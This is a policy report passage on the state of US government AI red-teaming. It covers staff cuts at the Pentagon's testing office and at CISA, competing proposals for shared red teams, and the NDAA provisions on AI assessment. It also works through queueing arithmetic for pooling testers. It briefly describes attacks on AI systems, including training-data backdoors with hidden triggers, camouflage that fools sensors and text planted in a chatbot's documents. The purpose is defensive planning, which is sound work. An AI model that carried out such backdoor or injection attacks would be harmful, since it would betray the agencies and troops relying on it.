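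Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the figure of 126 somewhat overstates the number of people affected. The office has also regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorised civilian posts as follows.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
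|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column falls 37 short of 126. Two directorates that the office abolished may account for some or all of the difference. One of them handled emerging technologies, policy and strategic initiatives, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). If its staff included people who knew how to test AI, losing them would matter more to red-teaming than the overall total does.

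The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and the office decided it no longer needed to be involved in others. Even so, there were nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, compared with about two before the staff cut. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and had less of the secure space needed to handle classified information.

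GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The action officers believed that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They were judging this risk just after their office had lost most of its posts, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. But they were doing the work themselves, and their account is consistent with the staffing figures.

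The administration accepts some of this risk on purpose. Defense News quotes Hegseth's November 2025 speech about buying weapons faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that waiting for a new weapon may endanger troops more than using one with less testing. This argument is more persuasive for a drone its maker can quickly repair than for an AI system with a weakness that an enemy could discover and keep secret until a war.

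Congress has resisted the cuts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to perform its legal duties. In an August 2026 letter, members of the armed services committees argued that the department was not meeting this requirement and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what testers have found.

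The Cyber Assessment Program is probably the line of the table most relevant to AI red-teaming. It fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, so the overall cut exaggerates the loss in the part of the office closest to red-teaming, although some of the nine posts may be vacant or held by new people. Most of the office's staff oversee other people's tests of aircraft, ships and vehicles. Losing them does little to reduce the number of people who can attack a model, but it leaves fewer officials independent enough to insist that a programme test its models this way and to read the results critically.

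### Red-team contracts at CISA

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, is the only case here in which red-teamers themselves are known to have lost work. Christopher Chenoweth, a tester on a CISA contract, wrote in March 2025 that the government had cut a red team and its support staff in late February, affecting more than 100 people, and a second red team soon afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* reported his account. CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team and said it had ended contracts to save money and eliminate duplication.

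Both accounts can be true if CISA kept its own employees and dropped contractors who worked beside them. CISA would then still have a red team, but with much less capacity, though neither account gives the number of testers who remain. The figure of more than 100 also includes support staff and comes from someone who had just lost the work.

CISA also lost about 774 employees to buyouts in 2025, including early retirements, and nearly every senior official left, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). The agency had added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, so the buyouts reversed about a third of that growth. Further layoffs followed in October.

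These were cyber red teams, and there is no sign that they tested AI models. Their loss matters because people experienced at breaking into computer systems are among the best candidates for an agency to retrain for AI work. Many of them may have moved to companies that serve other agencies, so the government could still hire them. But it would have to find them first, and teams that had learned to work together may have broken up by then.

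### The wider workforce and new hiring

GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the defence department lost more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10 per cent of the total. The department approved about 53,200 applications for deferred resignation, in which employees agreed to leave later. Because of the hiring freeze, it also hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years. Hegseth said the cuts were meant to make the government "more efficient and responsive", according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026).

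If AI red-teamers left at the average rate, a group of 50 would have lost five. Their rate might be higher, since people who can easily find another job have the most reason to accept an offer to resign. It might also be lower if managers protected rare specialists. GAO found that the department had not consistently analysed the effects of the reductions and had no plan to study the lessons, so it is poorly placed to find out. Officials in some parts of the department reported better organisation, and others reported strained capacity. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation that it collect and share the lessons.

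Meanwhile, the administration has started new schemes to recruit engineers. The Tech Force has added about 500, but they are spread across many agencies and kinds of engineering, and the total does not show how many of them test AI, let alone attack it. The War Force's announcement shows only that the administration intends to hire. A few dozen well-chosen recruits from either scheme could make a large difference to AI red-teaming while barely changing the department's staffing totals.

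GAO plans to hire its own AI experts, according to an article on its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). These experts would be well qualified to ask agencies how many AI red-teamers they have and which systems those people have tested, although they would not be a red team themselves.

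## Who has proposed shared red teams, and what would each create?

The NSCAI devoted one sentence to the idea of sharing AI red-teamers across projects and left nearly all the details open. An Air Force officer, a National Academies committee, the research organisation MITRE and some think tanks have since filled in some of them, in quite different ways. They disagree about whether the testers should work for the government and whether projects should be able to refuse a test, and most say little about who would pay. Congress has passed laws on assessing military AI, but the one closest to creating a shared red team sets up a team to write the rules for assessments, not a pool of people to carry them out.

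### What the Commission asked for

In the first chapter of its final report, summarised in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, NSCAI recommended dedicated red teams that would try to break AI systems and make them violate rules for appropriate behaviour. Because the necessary expertise was scarce, it also recommended that the defence department and ODNI consider "government-wide communities of AI red-teaming capabilities" that could serve several AI projects.

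The Commission firmly recommended creating red teams but was tentative about sharing them. An agency could follow its advice by hiring a team for one important project and considering a shared arrangement, even if it then decided against sharing. The chapter also gives little evidence that qualified staff are scarce. It cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, but the sample is small and the finding is about tools rather than staff.

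Horvitz and colleagues made a slightly different proposal in their guidance on responsible AI, published in April 2021, a month after the final report. They advise organisations to consider "enterprise-wide communities" of red-teamers, for example within one military service or one intelligence agency, "or higher". The Air Force and the NSA could each follow this advice by setting up a pool for its own projects, whereas the final report suggests sharing people across those boundaries. The difference matters most to small agencies. An agency with three AI projects could not keep five specialists busy, so it would gain little from its own pool but could borrow from a government-wide one.

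It is unclear how much of the government "government-wide" covers. The sentence is addressed only to the defence department and ODNI, which cannot give orders to the Department of Health and Human Services. But NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes that department, along with Energy, State and others, among those critical to national security, so the Commission may have wanted the communities to serve all of them.

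That 2020 document, an abridged version of the guidance, already suggests enterprise-wide communities and gives the same examples, but it lacks the remark about scarce expertise. The idea was therefore more than seven months old when the final report came out. The Commission may have kept it vague on purpose, since it said in 2020 that it wanted agencies to have the flexibility to write policies for their own needs.

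The word "communities" could mean a permanent unit with its own commander, or a list of people who keep their ordinary jobs and help one another a few weeks a year. The Commission did not propose a budget or say who would run the communities, whether contractors could join, or whether a project manager could turn the testers away. A permanent unit with the power to insist on a test would be a major change in how the government buys AI, while a mailing list would hardly change it.

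In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI also recommended a second shared group, a standing body of experts in the National AI Initiative Office that would advise agencies as needed and include specialists in adversarial techniques. An agency could have asked this body how to test a system, but would still have had to find someone to run the test.

### Who would do the testing

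In September 2021, Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, argued in the online journal Over the Horizon that the defence department should create one central AI red team. She had recently studied adversarial machine learning on a fellowship at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force’s Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, she returned and asked which organisation she could join to help defend the Air Force's algorithms. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, the service's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber operations, told her that no such organisation existed and that the job fell to her.

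Defense One reported that DeHenre wanted the team to come from the military ranks, but her own wording was broader. She asked for a team that the department would lead, task and staff, which could include its civilian employees, and she accepted that it might have to hire machine-learning talent under contract at first. In the long run, though, she thought some parts of warfare should not be outsourced, and that people who studied AI with war in mind would develop different tools from industry's.

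DeHenre expected military staff to be useful from the start because they could judge how an attack on an algorithm would affect a mission. She also expected them to learn the technical skills quickly by working alongside experienced specialists. This is the weakest part of her case, because she doesn't estimate how long the learning would take and officers rotate between posts. She also imagined that selection for the team might one day resemble selection for the Air Force Weapons School, an elite course for experienced officers. If the team had a similar reputation, ambitious people would compete to join it, and promotion boards would recognize the value of the posting.

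A single team would also give outsiders one point of contact, so a laboratory that discovered a new attack would know whom to tell. DeHenre wanted the team to handle the department's partnerships on adversarial machine learning with universities, research laboratories, allies and other agencies.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes a narrower but more detailed proposal for the Air Force. It recommends appointing a "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian with authority across the Air Force and the Space Force. The study committee found that nobody below the secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. In 2022 the Air Force had given an operations group commander the additional title of chief of AI test and operations, but not enough authority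 to change what other commands did.

The champion would direct the red teams. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same study, calls for dedicated, independent teams that can imitate a rival power and take part throughout a system's life. The committee wanted the teams to remain part of test and evaluation and to pass their findings to ordinary testers. It compared them to "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in Air Force training, and expected them to help develop defences as well as attacks on other countries' AI. The work on attacks might make the job more attractive, but the same scarce staff would then have a second set of customers.

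The National Academies committee had technical reasons for wanting the Air Force to do some of this research itself. It found that existing studies considered attacks that require unimpeded access to a model, which ordinary security should deny to an enemy of a deployed Air Force system. A military red team could concentrate on attacks that work from outside, such as camouflage that fools a sensor. It could also examine backdoors, in which an enemy corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. Because nobody can test for every possible trigger, the committee suggested that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the monitoring software detects the failure.

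It also proposed that the Air Force find staff by measuring the AI skills it already has, moving people with the right expertise into testing, and tracking them throughout their careers. The service has followed similar advice before. When a 2015 National Academies study recommended putting one person in charge of experimentation, the chief of staff gave the job to a general and approved two new bodies before the study was finished. That precedent is encouraging, but finding people who can attack an AI model is harder than appointing a general.

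A later proposal would give red-teaming to an existing defence department unit. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, written by a policy fellow, is mainly about benchmarks, but it recommends that the CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell also red-team models before the department buys them. The memo gives a reason similar to DeHenre's, which is that people inside the department know the missions and the classified threats better than a vendor could.

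Companies have a strong reason to fix flaws found before the purchase, because they still hope to win the contract. But testing that early would miss flaws in software added around the model later, such as the fictional chatbot's failure to respect clearance markings.

### Whether projects could refuse

MITRE, which runs research centres for the federal government, made the strongest case for compulsory testing in *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration. The memo recommends that independent parties red-team every high-risk AI system before the executive branch acquires it, and continue while it is in use. NIST or another suitable agency would write the standards, which would also apply to relevant contractors.

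The memo proposes that the new administration find out in its first 100 days which parts of the government and industry already have red-teaming skills. Within six months it would order agencies to arrange independent tests and report on them, and launch a National AI Center of Excellence to develop methods and standards. The centre would include three oversight offices. ODNI would cover the intelligence agencies, and a joint working group of NIST and the Commerce Department would cover civilian agencies. For the defence department, MITRE suggested the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, best known for its work against weapons of mass destruction, in consultation with the CDAO.

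Agencies would share their results as widely as possible within the government and, where feasible, with trusted companies. By the end of the first year, the administration would also start publishing as much as it could through a new centre for exchanging information about AI threats. None of the other proposals would share red-team findings this widely. Sharing could prevent much duplicated work where agencies use the same commercial model. Publication is harder to arrange for military and intelligence systems, because describing an unfixed flaw could help an enemy.

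MITRE's plan would share findings and standards more than staff. Agencies would identify independent experts in government and industry, but the plan doesn't propose a team for them to join. If such experts are as scarce as the Commission believed, a mandate would at first cause long waits for tests or many superficial ones. Supporters could reply that companies will train more red-teamers only when they can count on steady demand, which a mandate would provide. That seems right over several years, but it wouldn't help an agency that needed a test in the first six months. MITRE also has a modest interest in the outcome because its own AI red team might do some of the work, although it has no shareholders and isn't allowed to lobby.

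The mandate's effect would depend heavily on what counts as high-risk. The memo refers to March 2024 guidance from the White House budget office on AI that affects people's rights or safety. A targeting system clearly affects safety, but it is less clear that a chatbot summarising intelligence reports does, even if its mistakes could mislead a president. As the previous section's hypothetical calculation suggests, a small change in the definition could require dozens more testers.

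*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, favours keeping testing voluntary for now. It proposes making CAISI the federal government's centre of technical expertise on AI and its lead agency for AI risks. It also calls for CAISI and the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case AI companies stop cooperating. The report is mainly concerned with whether advanced models have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. One thorough test of a model for such capabilities could serve many agencies, but each agency would still have to test the system it built around the model.

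Egan and colleagues present their recommendations as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They regard the plan as an ambitious foundation for managing AI risks, but a high-level one that leaves open how agencies would implement it and what authority they would have. They write that many of its initiatives still need dedicated resources. The plan is executive branch policy, so a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

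### Who would pay

Cost gets little attention, even though most of these proposals involve hiring people whom private companies also want. MITRE mentions cost only in a note, where it sets the subject aside by saying that the administration already knows AI security needs proper funding. The National Academies committee wanted the testing champion to have the necessary resources and warned that leaders commonly underestimate the cost of modernising their digital systems, but it did not estimate what the red teams would cost.

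The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. It suggests taking part of the increase from $500 million set aside for AI in the regional and other combatant commands. The new money would pay for benchmarks, simulations and technical staff, but the memo includes no separate sum for red-teaming.

If one red-teamer costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and secure office space (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 33 people, slightly more than the 30 needed in the earlier calculation to test one in ten of the department's AI uses. If the true cost is close to this, money is a minor obstacle for a department of this size, and finding 33 people who can do the work is harder.

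### The proposals compared

"Not stated" in this table means that the proposal leaves the question open.

| Proposal | Level of government | Who belongs | Must projects take part? | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, final report | Government-wide, through the defence department and ODNI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Horvitz and colleagues | A military service, an intelligence agency or higher | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
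| DeHenre | Defence department | Department staff, with contractors at first | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| National Academies | Air Force and Space Force | Independent teams under a testing champion | Yes, as part of normal testing | The Air Force | Testers and officials planning investments |
| MITRE | Executive branch | Independent experts from government and industry | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Not stated | Oversight offices, other agencies and, where possible, companies and the public |
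| Federation of American Scientists | Defence department | The CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell | Yes, before purchase | The defence department | Officials choosing what to buy |
| Egan and colleagues | Federal government | CAISI's technical staff | No, but with a plan for compulsion | Federal funding for CAISI | Federal policymakers |

These choices would affect who, if anyone, tests the fictional chatbot. Suppose the agency that bought it is independent of the defence department, as the CIA is. DeHenre's team and the Air Force's would have no responsibility for the chatbot. CAISI might have tested the underlying language model for dangerous capabilities, but probably not the search software. Under the Commission's proposals, the agency could borrow testers if somebody had set up a community and the programme manager asked for help. Only MITRE's plan could force the agency to arrange an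 independent test, and only if the chatbot counted as high-risk.

The proposals are partly compatible. MITRE's mandate would give a government-wide pool a steady supply of work, and the pool would make the mandate easier to meet. The Air Force could keep its own team for aircraft and weapons and lend a specialist to another service when it had one to spare. The sharpest conflict is between DeHenre and MITRE over the use of outside experts. She would phase out contractors as military staff gained experience, whereas MITRE would continue to rely on independent experts wherever they worked. Her approach would build more skill inside the department, but MITRE's would probably get more systems tested if the department struggled to recruit or retain people.

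### What Congress has enacted

Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has taken place within the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold at the Institute for Law & AI count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. Many of these provisions are meant to speed up the use of AI, while others require the Defense Department to write standards and policies for it.

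Section 1533 comes closest to the proposals for shared testing. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, orders the defence secretary to establish a "cross-functional team for artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight". The head of the CDAO leads the team, which must develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models and a structure for governing them. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes the resulting requirements as mandatory and says they will cover models already in use as well as guidance for evaluating future ones.

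The law moves the department towards compulsory assessment, as MITRE wanted, but the team's stated purpose is to design assessments, so somebody else will have to supply the people who attack the models. A good framework could still help a shared red team a great deal by settling which systems need a full engagement. The CDAO has taken on this task soon after losing rank and many of its leaders.

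Two other sections deal with security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* summarises a requirement for a department-wide policy on AI and machine-learning security, with a report on threats and protective measures due by 31 August 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) describes a security framework for the department's AI, in which the costs of each requirement must be weighed against its benefits. ARI, which campaigned for section 1513, expects it to encourage vendors to protect their models against theft and corrupted training data. If they did, red teams could spend less time on basic flaws.

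The act also protects some existing testers. Legis1, a site that follows legislation, reports that section 1507 forbids eliminating certain cyber red teams and assessment capabilities without a certification to Congress. The provision came too late for the CISA contractors who lost their work early in 2025, and it covers cyber red teams rather than AI ones. It may still do more for the supply of AI red-teamers than the sections about AI, because it helps keep together people who could retrain for the work.

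Congress has also considered sharing test facilities. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft text for the fiscal 2027 defence act would create a central register of sites where the armed forces and their partners could test weapons and new technology, including sites owned by universities and companies. It would also authorise regional testing hubs. An AI red team could save months by borrowing a test range or secure laboratory instead of building its own, but the draft provision would not share the people who know how to use these facilities.

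## How would one red-team community serve many AI projects?

A shared community could be a central team that takes requests from projects, a federation of specialists who stay in their own agencies and are lent out, or a network that shares tools, findings and training but no people. A central team can cut waiting times the most if its testers can start work quickly on a system they have never seen. They often can't with classified systems, so a federation of a few agencies with similar systems is probably a better place to start. A network is cheap and worth having in any case, but it does little for an agency with no testers of its own.

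### A central team that takes requests

Suppose the agency with the fictional chatbot asked a central red team to test it. The programme manager would describe what the chatbot does, who uses it, how highly its data are classified and when analysts will begin to rely on it. A coordinator would check that the chatbot was ready for testing and rank the request on a single list with every other agency's.

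Testers who are new to a system lose time learning how it works, so they need good documentation. Horvitz and colleagues recommend that agencies document an AI system's training data, algorithms, connections to other systems and earlier test results. If a coordinator refused to book a team until those documents existed, testers could save a good deal of time, and project managers would have a reason to write the documents.

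A central team employs its testers full time. A team of 25 could include a speech recognition specialist whom no single agency could keep busy, and it could promote testers within the same line of work. Testers can also easily reuse what they learn, because someone who planted text in one agency's chatbot can try the same thing on the next agency's.

Access to classified systems is much harder. Someone with a Top Secret clearance can see a programme's secrets only if the programme agrees that they need to. The US military's cyber red teams have a similar problem, because the instruction that governs them, the Department of Defense's *DOD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), requires the official responsible for a network to authorise their access for each event. The instruction does remove one delay by ordering a standard process for developing tools, so that an accredited team doesn't need separate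 approval to use its tool kit on a defence network. AI red teams might benefit even more from such a process, since much of their software is research code.

The central team would send its report to the programme manager and to a senior official with the power to delay the launch. If only the manager saw the report, a manager with a deadline could ignore it.

The main danger of a central red team is that every project would depend on one budget and one chain of command. Oliverio reported that by February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts. If the red team were that short of staff, every project would suffer at once. Testers who move to a new system every two months may also never learn any mission well.

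### A federation that lends specialists

In a federation, testers stay on their own agency's payroll and work mainly on its projects. A coordinator keeps a list of who can do what and matches available specialists to requests. The Commerce Department's AI testers planned a similar arrangement for a taskforce. MeriTalk reported that its members would lend expertise, infrastructure and resources and run joint red-teaming exercises.

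The military's cyber red teams are the closest working model. Each belongs to a military service or defence agency. The NSA certifies the teams, and US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, accredits them to work across Department of Defense networks. A client with a self-contained job, such as testing a new system, can book a team directly. If the job might overlap with the work of Cyber Command's own forces, the client must send the request to Cyber Command. The department also requires joint training standards, partly so that teams can reinforce one another. An agency borrowing an AI red-teamer would need a similar standard, because it may have nobody qualified to judge the person's skills.

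Access is easier than for a central team because the host agency's own specialist already has the right clearances. That specialist could search the chatbot's real store of reports while two borrowed testers attacked an unclassified copy filled with invented reports. The host would receive the full test results, and the coordinator would receive a version without the secret details. The borrowed testers would also bring what they learned back to their own agencies.

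Setting priorities is the weak point, because every specialist has a boss whose own projects come first. Agencies are also likely to be busy at the same time, for example when a vendor releases a model that they all want to use, so loans would stop just when agencies needed them most. An agency with no specialists also has nothing to lend in return.

*Sharing within limits* (2018) addresses part of this problem with a mathematical model of two services, such as telephone systems, that turn callers away when all their servers are busy. It proposes that each service keep its own servers but lend idle ones when the other is full. Merging completely can leave the better-supplied service worse off than it was alone, so it would refuse to merge. Red-teamers are harder to lend than telephone servers because a tester may be away for two months, while a call ends in minutes.

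### A network that shares no people

Members of a network exchange test software, descriptions of attacks and lessons from past engagements, and they train one another's staff. The cyber red teams are supposed to do all this and also lend people. The instruction that governs them requires the NSA to run a forum for sharing intelligence and hostile techniques, and to hold a regular "Red Team Huddle". The services and agencies that own the teams must pay to collect, maintain and distribute the teams' tools.

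A network has few requests to handle, so three or four people could answer questions, choose which tools to maintain and send out urgent warnings before routine findings. Each agency chooses what to report. Nobody needs access to another agency's systems, although a classified finding still needs a cleared reader with a secure way to receive it.

That freedom can ruin a network, because members have reasons not to contribute. Writing up a finding for strangers takes time that a busy team would rather spend on its next engagement, and an agency may not want others to know how easily somebody broke its system. If few members contribute, the collection goes out of date. Even a good collection won't help an agency with no staff who can use the tools.

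### The arithmetic of pooling

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five agencies have one red team each. Each agency makes four requests a year, and a job takes two months on average. Requests arrive at random, job lengths vary at random, and each team takes jobs in the order they arrive. Mathematicians call each agency's queue an M/M/1 queue, where the 1 is the number of teams serving it.

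The share of its time that a team spends working, written ρ, is 4 × 2 ÷ 12, or two-thirds. The average wait before a job starts is:

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × job length = 2 × 2 months = 4 months

The wait is long even though each team is idle a third of the time, because requests sometimes bunch together and a team can't save its idle weeks for later.

Now suppose the agencies pool their teams and keep a single queue, which makes it an M/M/5 queue. As van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain, separate queues allow one server to stand idle while jobs wait for another, and a single queue prevents this. They give the Erlang C formula for the probability, C, that a new request has to wait. For five teams it can be written as:

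C = A ÷ (A + (1 − ρ) × B)

Here A is a⁵ ÷ 5! and B is 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + a³ ÷ 3! + a⁴ ÷ 4!, where a is the average number of teams at work, or 5 × ρ. The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 5! is 120. In this case a is 3.33, A is 3.43 and B is 21.2, which makes C 0.327. The average wait is:

C × job length ÷ (5 × (1 − ρ)) = 0.327 × 2 ÷ 1.67 = 0.39 months, or about 12 days

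Pooling cuts the wait from four months to 12 days without adding staff, but the calculation assumes that a team works as fast on another agency's system as on its own. If unfamiliar systems lengthen the average job by just over three weeks, to 2.75 months, ρ rises to 0.917 and a to 4.58. A is then 16.9, B is 50.5 and C is 0.80, so the average wait is 5.3 months, longer than the four months when each agency keeps its own team.

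| Arrangement | Average job | Share of time teams are busy | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Average time from request to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate teams | 2 months | 67% | 67% | 4 months | 6 months |
| One pool | 2 months | 67% | 33% | 12 days | 2.4 months |
| One pool | 2.5 months | 83% | 62% | 1.9 months | 4.4 months |
| One pool | 2.75 months | 92% | 80% | 5.3 months | 8 months |

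The wait rises steeply because the pool loses most of its spare capacity. Five teams can complete 30 jobs a year at two months a job, well above the 20 requests, but fewer than 22 at 2.75 months. The pooled wait matches the original four months when the average job takes about 2.7 months, roughly a third longer than before.

The model assumes that all teams are equally able, that nobody withdraws a request, and that many jobs are short while a few are very long. Real agencies would not fit these assumptions exactly. Actual engagements probably vary less in length, since the rules of engagement usually fix an end date. If every job took exactly two months, the average wait for a separate team would be two months instead of four. Agencies can also book ahead when they know roughly when a system will launch. Pooling would therefore probably save less time than in the example, though the danger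 from slower work would remain.

Pooling red-teamers is worthwhile when their skills transfer between projects. Someone who has attacked one chatbot that searches documents can probably start on another within days. An expert in fooling image classifiers would need much longer to test a submarine's sonar software, because they would have to learn what sonar operators do and get permission to hear the recordings. Clearances, access to data and knowledge of a mission don't transfer so easily.

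Much of this delay need not take up the testers' time. If the host arranges clearances, accounts and a test copy while its request is still in the queue, the job may take little more than two months. Good preparation by hosts could therefore add as much capacity to the pool as hiring another team.

A small pool can also bring most of the benefit. If only two of the five agencies shared their teams, their average wait would fall from 4 months to 1.6 months, and if three did, it would fall to 27 days. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes a related result, that sharing even a small part of total capacity greatly shortens queues when demand is close to capacity. An intelligence agency could therefore share teams with one or two others whose clearances and systems resemble its own.

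Larger pools also need proportionally less spare capacity. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues describe a rule under which the number of spare servers (here, red teams) grows with the square root of the workload. If a workload that keeps four teams busy needs two spare teams, one that keeps 16 busy needs four. A single pool would then need 20 teams, whereas four separate pools would need 24.

Pooling can also change how people behave, which these formulas ignore. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* examines patient records from a hospital emergency department between 2007 and 2010. Giving physicians their own queues was associated with a 17 per cent shorter average stay and a 9 per cent shorter wait, relative to a control group. One plausible reason is that people work harder to clear their own queue. Red-teamers in a large pool might likewise feel less responsible for its backlog, although treating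 emergency patients is very different from running a six-week engagement.

### When requests exceed capacity

If the five agencies made 40 requests a year, the pool's backlog would grow by at least ten requests a year, whatever order it took them in. Pooling can make such overloads worse. In the simulations in *Chasing Tails* (2026), too many customers joined shared queues despite the long waits. With five servers, demand 10 per cent above capacity and customers who valued the service highly, the queue length was 26.4 with pooling and 3.4 with separate queues. Project managers might likewise request too many tests if tests were free, because each request mostly delays other people's projects.

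Someone therefore has to refuse requests. The defence department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department had no unified approach to prioritising its cyber red teams' missions, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024). Under the 2024 instruction, the chief information officer must create a process with the operational test office and the heads of the department's various parts, but the instruction does not specify which requests should come first.

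A sensible ranking of AI systems would start with how much harm a failure could do and how likely an enemy is to try to cause one. It would also consider whether the test can still change anything, since a short test before launch may be more useful than a thorough one afterwards. A model that 12 agencies use should usually come before an equally risky model that only one uses. A targeting aid would probably come first by these standards, then the fictional chatbot, then a program that drafts routine letters. The coordinator could give the letter-writing program a two-day review with automated tools, and keep one team free for emergencies.

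Legal deadlines can disrupt any ranking. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires assessment of the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA, and the team that oversees the work ends by 2030. If most programmes wait until the final year, even a well-run pool of testers could not handle all the requests. The department could avoid this by giving programmes different dates.

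The community should also record the requests it refuses. Parts of the defence department must report their unmet requests for cyber red teams each year to inform budgets. A similar report for AI would provide some of the missing evidence on the size of the shortage, although it would leave out the needs of managers who never thought to ask.

### Who pays

If a central budget covers the tests, small agencies can afford them, but managers have little reason to limit their requests. Charging projects for each test discourages trivial requests, but it gives a manager who fears the result an excuse not to ask. It also makes the testers depend on pleasing the people whose work they attack. It might be better to give each agency a yearly allowance of centrally funded testing time, though agencies would argue over their shares.

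The services and agencies that own the cyber red teams pay for their training and tools, while the NSA and Cyber Command provide money and staff for certification and accreditation. NAIAC, a federal advisory committee on AI, proposed another model in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The Commerce Department would lead several agencies in jointly sponsoring an AI response team, with support from interested agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy. The team could work on both civilian and highly classified problems.

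Agencies with unequal workloads will find it harder to agree to pool their teams. Suppose two agencies have one team each and jobs again average two months. One agency makes a single request a year and waits 12 days on average, while the other makes five and waits ten months. If they pool their teams, both wait about 20 days. The busy agency's wait falls by more than nine months, but the quiet one's rises by eight days, so it has no reason to agree unless the busy one pays it or lets its requests go first.

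### Independence and closeness

A red team that works closely with a project may soften its report to avoid conflict, while one that works separately may misunderstand the system. The National Academies committee concluded that testing AI requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users than traditional testing does. A model's performance can change significantly with every update, so an outsider's knowledge soon goes out of date. MITRE, however, wants independent parties to test high-risk systems.

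An agency can largely have both independence and closeness. Independence depends mostly on who pays and promotes the testers and who can alter their report, while closeness depends on what the testers know and whom they can talk to. A tester could sit beside the chatbot's engineers for six weeks and stay independent, as long as somebody outside the project wrote the tester's appraisal and the engineers could correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions.

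A few "trusted agents" in the host organisation help the cyber red teams plan and coordinate their work. These agents sign non-disclosure agreements and may not tell colleagues when an operation will begin. Afterwards the host receives the findings and must plan the repairs. It must also send the assessment to the department's chief information security officer, so that somebody outside the host can check that the repairs worked.

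Testers can still become less independent over time. By a third engagement with the same contractor, they may share its engineers' assumptions. Replacing the whole team would bring a fresh view, but the new testers would need the learning time that was so harmful in the queueing example. Replacing one or two members at a time is probably a reasonable compromise.

### What projects can reuse

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal and includes case studies. A red team can use it to check whether its threat model omits a known kind of attack. If two agencies describe their findings in its terms, a third can tell when they have found the same weakness. But the catalogue is little help with unintentional failures, such as the chatbot's tendency to drop the word "unconfirmed", and it cannot show which attack matters most to a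 particular mission.

Test tools can also serve many projects. In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software that helps users measure how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. A shared community could add its own tests to a common library and pay someone to maintain them. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a repository of benchmarks for the defence department, and red teams could supply it with repeatable versions of their successful attacks. An agency that reused a test would still have to adapt it to its own data and users.

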